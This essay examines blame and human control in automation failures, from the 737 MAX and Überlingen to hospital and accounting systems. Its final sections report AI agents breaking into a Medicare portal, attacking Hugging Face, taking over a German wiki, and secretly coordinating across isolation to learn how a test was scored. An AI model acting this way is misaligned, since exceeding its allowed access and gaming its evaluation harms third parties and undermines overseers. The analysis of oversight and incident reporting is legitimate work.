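Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds and correct it. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. McDermid cites the principle that "ought implies can", which here means that designers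 must make sure pilots are able to override a system if they have a duty to do so.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew, with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Their written report left out that step and the stall warning that had shaken the control column for most of the flight. Mechanics therefore did not find the fault. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, tried to counteract MCAS for several minutes and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

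Boeing then told airlines how to respond to such a failure, and soon afterwards about MCAS itself. The FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Like the managers of the van company, the people with the most control knew about the danger and had time to act, in this case more than four months. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots had cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

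The second crew also made mistakes. They left the engines at take-off power, which made the aircraft so fast. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the crew's performance. The complaint is fair, because a safety investigation should explain everything that contributed to a crash. But the two pilots deserve little of the blame, because they had only a few minutes to deal with a fault that Boeing had built into the aircraft.

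### One man's trial and a company's settlements

American prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. They accused him of deceiving the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed and that had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much more powerful they had made MCAS, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

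Boeing's own case took longer and never reached a jury.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charge Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agree to defer the case if it pays and reforms |
| October 2022 | Judge Reed O'Connor finds that prosecutors broke the law by not consulting the victims' families |
| 2024 | Prosecutors decide that Boeing has broken the agreement. Boeing agrees to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejects the terms |
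| May 2025 | Prosecutors and Boeing reach a new deal with no guilty plea |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge |
| 31 March 2026 | A federal appeals court upholds the dismissal |
| May 2026 | The court refuses to hear the families' case again |

Under the 2025 deal, Boeing agreed to pay the victims' families $444.5 million, pay a $243.6 million fine, and spend $455 million on safety, quality and compliance. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), but said he had no power to reject it. In the latest ruling, the appeals court said it has no jurisdiction to review the dismissal, Curley reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

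Prosecutors defended the deal by saying a jury might acquit Boeing. Forkner's quick acquittal makes that plausible, although his jury may have doubted that he was the right defendant. WTOP's *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports Boeing's claim that more than 60 families supported the deal, while dozens of others fought it. Paul Cassell, the lawyer for the families who opposed it, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the appeals court first told them they had complained too early and then told them they were too late.

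Boeing was treated more gently than its employee Forkner in one respect, because he risked years in prison while the company could offer money and reforms, break the agreement, and negotiate another. But Forkner did get a public verdict, which neither Boeing nor the families ever will. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports that each victim's estate receives an equal share of the new fund, about $1.28 million. French families got a conviction with a trivial fine, while American prosecutors obtained a great deal of money without convicting anyone. A court that could impose both a conviction and a large payment would serve victims better than one that could impose only one of them.

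### Two orders over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were on a collision course at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich. Peter Nielsen, the controller on duty, noticed the conflict and, 43 seconds before the aircraft would meet, told the Tupolev to descend.

Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the system's command was to climb, but Nielsen repeated his order and they kept descending. The aircraft collided and all 71 people on board died, 52 of them children.

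Nielsen did not know about the system's instruction, because the system did not send its instructions to controllers. The pilots had to choose within seconds between his instruction and the system's, and the rules did not make clear which had priority. Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions.

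Skyguide had left Nielsen in a poor position to help. His only colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years, so Nielsen was running two workstations, and he was busy with a delayed Airbus at the other one. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the collision alert on his screen was off. They had also disconnected the main telephone lines, and the backup line was faulty. A German controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to ring Zurich, but could not get through.

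Any one of several people could have prevented the crash by making a different decision that day or earlier. Nielsen, who gave the wrong order, had the least opportunity to do so. This crash also followed a warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying a total of 677 people came within metres of colliding when one crew obeyed a controller's mistaken order and the other obeyed its avoidance system. International rules still did not settle which of the two crews should obey when the aircraft collided over Überlingen.

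ICAO has since made clear that pilots must follow the collision avoidance system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Airbus has gone further and built autopilots that can fly the avoidance manoeuvre themselves. This takes a decision away from people in an emergency, but it arguably increases human control, because people who had years to think decided in advance which instruction should take priority.

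### The controller and his managers

In February 2004, Vitaly Kaloyev, who had lost his wife and both children in the collision, went to Nielsen's home near Zurich and stabbed him to death. Kaloyev said he had wanted an apology. Skyguide's director did not apologise to the families until the investigators published their final report three months later.

Nobody can know whether an earlier apology from the company would have saved Nielsen. The murder of a controller is also so rare that it is weak evidence of how people usually react to accidents. But the case shows the needs that Dekker's first question (who was hurt, and what do they need?) is meant to uncover. For nearly two years, Kaloyev had someone to blame but no adequate account of what had happened. Nielsen needed protection that a promise of leniency from his employer could not give him.

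A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007 and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the fourth person convicted received a suspended fine. The verdict matched blame to control more closely than most do, because the managers had years in which to stop leaving one controller alone at night. The possibility of a conviction also gives other managers a reason to end such practices before anyone dies. Some safety specialists would object that prosecuting managers makes them hide staffing problems, but Skyguide's practice was already well known.

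After Japan's near miss, by contrast, the courts convicted both the trainee controller who had confused the two flight numbers and the colleague supervising him, even though nobody had died. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. Controllers in Japan who make a similar mistake now have an obvious reason to say as little as possible about it.

### Air India 171 and the wait for a final report

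On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* summarises the preliminary report that India's investigators issued a month later. About three seconds after take-off, the fuel switches for the two engines moved to "cutoff" one second apart. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not. The pilots moved the switches back within 10 to 14 seconds, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover.

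The preliminary report did not blame anyone, but it paraphrased this one exchange without identifying the speakers and left out the rest of the conversation. That was almost certain to make people look for a pilot to blame. In February 2026 an Italian newspaper claimed that the final report would call the act "almost certainly" intentional, and named the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, as the main suspect. Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* adds that one of the Italian newspaper's anonymous sources called admitting a pilot's guilt a "sustainable sacrifice", given Western pressure over Indian airlines' safety rating.

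Others have an interest in the opposite conclusion. Chitra, in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*, reports that an Indian pilots' federation ran tests that it says point to an electrical or systems failure. Sabharwal's family also objects to the accusations, which he cannot answer himself.

There was still no full report in August 2026, though *Indien* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de, says that India had moved away from the theory of a faulty switch. If a pilot did cut off the fuel on purpose, a just culture would not protect him. But an accusation that serious needs evidence the public can examine, which a leak cannot supply. The delay also does harm. Daily Excelsior's *Aviation's Accountability Gap* complains that passengers have seen neither an explanation nor any correction. Investigators could partly address this by regularly publishing what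 they have ruled out and why, even before they know the cause.

### How far other industries should copy aviation

Flying is very safe. McDermid cites a rate of one fatal accident for every 2.5 million flights in 2018, the year of the Lion Air crash. Accidents are also a biased sample, because flights on which a pilot noticed a problem and dealt with it don't get long investigation reports. Three disasters therefore cannot show that aviation's methods usually fail.

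The three accidents show where the methods are weak. Before each one, somebody had survived a similar failure, but the information did not lead to a repair in time. The relevant reports were harder to spot than they seem in hindsight, because they lay among thousands of others. Still, Airbus knew of 20 incidents, and after Lion Air the FAA had its own estimate of future crashes. More protection for reporters would probably not have helped much in those two cases. It might have helped the mechanics in Jakarta if the earlier crew left things out because they were afraid, but nobody has shown that they were.

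Aviation does much better after an accident. Few other industries examine accidents as thoroughly or publish as much of what they find. The BEA made 41 recommendations after Flight 447, on subjects from stall training to search and rescue. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots now have to train for it in a simulator.

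Aviation deserves a more cautious endorsement as a model of human control. Its designers have often assumed that pilots will recognise a fault and select the right procedure within a known reaction time. That assumption was plainly wrong for the MAX, and BEA's criticism of the safety model suggests that the problem goes beyond one manufacturer. Other industries should copy aviation's simulator training, but also test the assumption with ordinary operators who don't know what is about to fail.

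Aviation is also a poor guide to what happens outside its institutions. Its rules restrain investigators and employers, but they didn't protect Nielsen from being killed by a grieving father, the Japanese controllers from prosecution or Sabharwal from blame in the newspapers. Much of what works in aviation depends on conditions that other industries lack, including licensed operators, recorders on every airliner and regulators who can ground a whole fleet.

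### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers, including Airbus, have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise on long flights while the other rests. Airlines could then use two pilots on flights that now need three or four. A more distant idea is a single pilot for the whole flight.

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group of research institutes led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. In results published in 2025, the researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that even the first is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and has nobody to catch mistakes or share the work when something fails. A pilot who has just woken up also needs time before thinking clearly. EASA set aside its plans for new rules and turned first to cockpit technology that could make two-pilot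 flights safer.

Flight 447 supports the worry about waking the other pilot. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft had stalled, and he never worked out what was wrong. Under the proposal, a crew of two would have no one else to call. The 2015 Germanwings crash is another reason for caution. A co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing 150 people.

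Supporters can answer that Flight 447 crashed with two pilots at the controls, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety. They can also expect automation to improve. Small aircraft can already carry a system that lands them automatically if the pilot collapses. A future airliner might keep itself steady after losing its speed readings and give the pilot time to think, which would have helped the crew of Flight 447 more than a third pilot's opinion.

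The proposal would also affect reporting. When two pilots misread a display, either can report it, and each can correct the other's memory. A lone pilot who dozes off for five minutes is the only person who could report it, and may not know it happened. Airlines would probably want to film the pilot, and pilots would want to know who may watch the recording.

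## Hospitals, control rooms, accounting software and AI agents

Nurses, ship's engineers and shopkeepers also depend on automated systems, but few get the simulator training that pilots do or the legal protection that European aviation gives to people who report errors. AI agents differ even more from aviation, because they may run with no operator watching.

### The wrong drug from the cabinet

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative midazolam, also known by the brand name Versed, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient about to have a scan. Vaught used an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally unlocks only the drugs on a patient's record. She typed "VE" and found nothing, because the cabinet listed the drug as midazolam.

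She then used the override, which unlocks many more drugs. She typed "VE" again and took the first result. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died the next day.

Overrides were routine at the hospital. Vaught said that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days, and that nurses could not get a bag of fluids without one. She testified that a computer upgrade had caused long delays and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. Other witnesses agreed that delays were common. Vaught's use of an override is therefore weak evidence that she was careless.

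What she did next is harder to excuse. Midazolam comes as a liquid and vecuronium as a powder. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front, and missed a warning on the cap that the drug causes paralysis. The anaesthetist in Dekker's example made a similar mistake, but his two vials looked alike. Vaught had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

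The cabinet was also badly designed. Nurses sometimes need a drug urgently, so it allowed overrides, but this made a drug that stops a patient's breathing about as easy to get as a bag of fluids. Michael Cohen of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety organisation, said vecuronium should not have been so accessible even with an override. The institute recommends that cabinets require at least five letters in a search, so that a nurse who types "VERSE" is not offered vecuronium.

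### Whether to prosecute the nurse

Soon after Murphey's collapse, Vaught told colleagues what she had done, and the hospital dismissed her in January 2018. The hospital did not report the error to federal or state regulators, although the law required it to. It told the county medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes and did not mention vecuronium. It also reached a settlement that prevents Murphey's family from discussing the details of her death.

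The state nursing board at first took no action against Vaught. It reversed that decision after prosecutors charged her in 2019, and revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The prosecutors said the case was about one nurse's gross neglect and was not an attack on nursing. Their argument is stronger than many of the nurse's supporters admit. Nurses override medication cabinets every day and avoid injecting the wrong drug by reading the label, which a sick patient cannot check for them.

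The American Nurses Association objected that the verdict criminalised the honest reporting of mistakes, and other groups predicted that nurses would hide their errors. These organisations represent nurses, and they were predicting what nurses would do rather than measuring it. But Vaught's admissions ended up in a state investigator's report, so a nurse who makes the same mistake today has an obvious reason to call a lawyer before talking to her manager.

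Whether the conviction was compatible with just culture depends on which definition of just culture is used. Both Marx and Tennessee law require conscious disregard of the danger for recklessness, and the jury apparently did not believe that Vaught had shown it. Under Marx's method, she should therefore not have been punished. Negligent homicide requires only that she should have noticed the danger and that missing it was a gross departure from ordinary care. The European aviation definition does not protect gross negligence, so it might have allowed the prosecution.

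The decision to prosecute only Vaught is much harder to defend. A state investigator testified that the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", yet the state brought no charges against it. Vaught made her mistakes within minutes and admitted them, whereas whoever decided what to tell the medical examiner had time to think. No version of just culture protects concealment. Keeping Vaught away from patients until she had retrained would have dealt with the danger she posed, and convicting her did nothing about the cabinet or the hospital's silence.

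### More alarms than anyone can answer

Control-room operators may face hundreds of warnings, far more than the few Vaught missed. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds. Their display showed a valve as open when it was stuck shut. The information they needed was among the alarms, but they had no realistic way to find it.

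The alarm guideline EEMUA 191, which first appeared in 1999, sets rough limits on what one operator can handle.

| Situation | Number of alarms | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Steady operation | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Steady operation | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| Steady operation | More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
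| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |

By this standard, the Milford Haven operators received well over twice the number of alarms that counts as definitely excessive. Johnsen and Park list poor alarm management among the causes of several disasters, including the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. The Norwegian audits show that the industry has known about the problem for decades without solving it.

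One reason may be that alarms protect the people who install them from blame. After an accident, an engineer who left out an alarm may have to explain why, while one who added it can say that the operator had a warning. If every engineer reasons this way, the operator gets too many warnings to use. A just culture that protects engineers might therefore improve human control by making it safer for them to remove alarms.

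Operators also work around bad alarms. A technician on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where 11 people died in 2010, testified that the crew had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. The decision was dangerous, but the false alarms were a real problem.

Every alarm also leaves a record that the operator received a warning. After an accident, a lawyer can pick out the important alarm from a list of 275 and ask why the operator ignored it. A fair investigator should count how many others sounded in the same few minutes. If the number was far above the EEMUA limits, missing one is almost no evidence of carelessness. But the limits are only rules of thumb, and an operator who ignores the first alarm in a quiet hour may have done something wrong.

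### The Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board. It drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground. The crew took 39 minutes to restore enough power to manoeuvre, and helicopters lifted off more than 450 passengers.

Norway's safety investigators found that the engines had too little lubricating oil. The tanks were 28% to 40% full, while the engine maker recommended about 70%. As the ship pitched and rolled, the pumps could not draw oil reliably, and the engines shut down automatically to prevent damage.

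Between 5 a.m. and about 9 a.m. that day, the running engines had raised 18 alarms for low oil. The crew accepted each one, and it cleared within seconds. In a rolling ship, oil moves around in the tank, so an alarm that starts and stops is easy to dismiss. Eighteen alarms in four hours is well within the EEMUA limits for steady operation, so counting alarms would not have revealed the problem. The alarms indicated that oil was low in one engine at a time, but not that the same cause could stop all the engines at once.

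Johnsen and Park compare the accident with one on the Sjøborg, a supply ship that also lost power in 2019 after alarms that its crew did not understand or resolve. Better alarms would have helped in both cases, but filling the Viking Sky's tanks would have removed the hazard.

The automatic shutdown is a harder question of control. It makes sense to stop an engine before it destroys itself, but a captain drifting towards rocks might prefer to ruin the engine and save the ship. A shutdown that cannot take the danger to the ship into account does not respond to the most important reason in the situation. But letting the crew override it might have gained only a few minutes, because an engine without oil soon fails anyway.

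A just culture would not automatically excuse the engineers who cleared the alarms, but it would require investigators to find out what oil level their employer had told them to maintain and whether anyone had explained why it mattered in bad weather. If the crew followed their instructions, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote them.

### Money that was never missing

In the British Post Office scandal, the operators could not see inside the system at all. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches belonged to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who often ran a shop in the same building. They entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, the Post Office demanded that they pay the difference.

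Horizon was less autonomous than a driverless van, but it calculated branch balances by itself, and nobody in the branch could inspect how. In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser found that software faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

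Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases. Many other sub-postmasters used their savings to replace money that had never been missing. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

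The inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate.

The sub-postmasters did report the problem. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, lost the case in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

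The Post Office also used convictions to discourage complaints. In 2010 a court jailed Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmaster from Surrey, for 15 months for theft. Shortly before her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault that affected about 60 branches and noted that it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's accuracy. After her conviction, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

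This is one of the clearest examples of a moral crumple zone, because the people blamed had almost no control and in many cases had made no mistake. It also reveals a weakness in the usual just culture tests. The first question in Reason's decision tree is whether the person intended the act, which assumes that investigators know what the person did. Here the evidence of the act came from the faulty system, so an investigator could have worked through the whole tree conscientiously and still concluded that Misra was a thief.

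Investigators therefore have to check that the machine's records are accurate before they judge the operator. The Post Office had little incentive to do so, since it was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and its whole business depended on Horizon. An independent body that reviewed all the helpline calls would at least have noticed that many unconnected people were reporting the same thing.

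### The presumption that computers work

English law made it easier for the Post Office to win. Until 2000, anyone who used a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal this rule, and Parliament did. The courts then went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there was evidence otherwise.

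A defendant can in theory defeat the presumption by pointing to a fault, but the evidence of faults in Horizon was in Fujitsu's and the Post Office's records. Sub-postmasters needed those records to identify a fault, and the Post Office resisted requests for them on the grounds that the sub-postmasters had not identified one.

The presumption has a sensible purpose. Criminal courts constantly rely on phone records, breath tests and bank statements, and trials would take far longer if an expert had to vouch for each machine. The old rule was also not very effective, because a witness could satisfy it by testifying that he had noticed nothing wrong. Horizon seemed to work well most of the time, so a Post Office manager could probably have given that testimony honestly.

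A better rule would depend on how much the case relies on the computer. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed in 2021 that parties who rely on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults, its security history and its audits. Such disclosure would take little effort for a well-run system and would have exposed many of Horizon's problems. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began consulting on how courts should treat evidence from software.

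Parliament quashed most of the convictions by law in May 2024. It moved quickly once ministers had decided to act, but this was more than four years after Fraser's ruling.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages the government released in November.

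| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email about 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
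| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell anyone in the government. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. The company discovered the breach when it reviewed old runs after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he explained OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but admitted it should have informed those affected "much sooner". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that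 Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to their technical counterparts.

Early reports are often wrong, so waiting for more facts has some merit. On 18 September, officials told the responsible minister that there was no evidence of access to data, although the agent had retrieved non-public statistics. But a company can send a short warning and correct it later. European pilots have 72 hours to report a serious event, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems within days. Kwon said that OpenAI had since changed its practice and told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

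The government was slow too, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. Information Age also reports that the security chief of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Delaying publication can protect a system until someone has repaired it, but it also keeps other organisations from checking their own.

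### Who was the operator?

An operator is the person closest to the running system who is expected to watch it or act on it. The agent may not have had one in June. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they should not. He presented this as a new precaution, so presumably nobody was watching the agent closely enough to stop it.

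OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, more than people could have watched directly. At one minute per run, one person would need about 1,900 years to watch a billion of them. Real-time alarms reduce this burden, but they can overwhelm people, as they did at Milford Haven. Control therefore has to come mainly from the people who decide beforehand what an agent can reach. They could have blocked the agents' internet access or limited it to a list of approved sites.

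Several companies may share that responsibility. OpenAI describes an incident at Irregular, an outside firm that was testing its models. The models were instructed to break into a simulated target and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The fictional target's name happened to match a real internet domain. Irregular's staff had the most direct control over the test, while OpenAI controlled the models. Without a prior agreement on who would check the connection, each company could reasonably assume the other had done so.

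Services Australia also had some control, because it could have repaired its portal earlier. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". But Services Australia was still the victim, and the weakness in its portal does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility for what its agent did.

Kwon answered for the company and apologized at the hearing, more than three months after the agent ran. That was too late to give anyone control of the agent, because the tracing condition requires someone who understood it and accepted responsibility for it before it ran.

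### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers.

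These findings suggest that accountability lies with the people who designed the test and the isolation. They also show why an outside investigation is useful, since a company examining its own agents has an interest in describing them as unpredictable to make its staff look less careless. But METR, unlike the NTSB, has no legal power to demand documents or question employees, so it depends on what a company agrees to share.

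Investigators do not have to promise an AI agent leniency to learn what it did, as they might with a nurse or pilot, because its messages and actions are usually on record. But people still have to decide to search the records, which is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

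### What the staff and the company owed

The OpenAI employees who sent the email to a public inbox may have made an honest error. Security researchers routinely report weaknesses to such inboxes, but here OpenAI's own agent had exploited the weakness, which made it a matter for the government as well as technicians. OpenAI should not punish the employees if other experienced security staff might have made the same choice. It should give them a rule about whom to call, and let them contact the authorities themselves if their managers delay.

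The managers who let four weeks pass have a weaker excuse. Kwon said the situation was new, but the Hugging Face attack had been public since July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that, in another incident, OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* adds that the company discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI responded, correctly, that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, but a company does not need a standard to tell someone that it has broken into their computers.

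Unlike Cruise, which left a crucial fact out of its crash reports, OpenAI volunteered information that Australia might never have found. Punishing OpenAI severely for the email would teach other companies to keep quiet, but praising it would overlook the four weeks of silence. It would be fairest to penalise the delay and not use the content of the report in any case about the breach itself.

Australia is considering something similar. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Another suggests protecting AI developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, as Australia's "limited use" rules already do for cyber security. Those rules restrict how the government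 may use what a company tells it, but the company can still be prosecuted on other evidence. NASA's reporting system for pilots offers a similar kind of confidentiality.

The review also suggests a new crime. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company could be guilty if a model it developed does something harmful and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to find an individual operator who intended the harm, which suits systems that run without an operator. A court would find it difficult to decide which steps are reasonable, because the companies that build these models know far more about the available precautions. The proposed AI regulator could help by setting minimum precautions in advance.

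These proposals are compatible if the law protects what a company reports promptly but punishes concealment and failure to take precautions. They could easily conflict if prosecutors may use a company's report to show that its precautions were inadequate. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, so Parliament still has time to settle this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

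The government has not published the review itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Some secrecy is reasonable while similar weaknesses remain unfixed. But the government has called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and other organisations with similar portals can learn little from the recommendations without the findings behind them.
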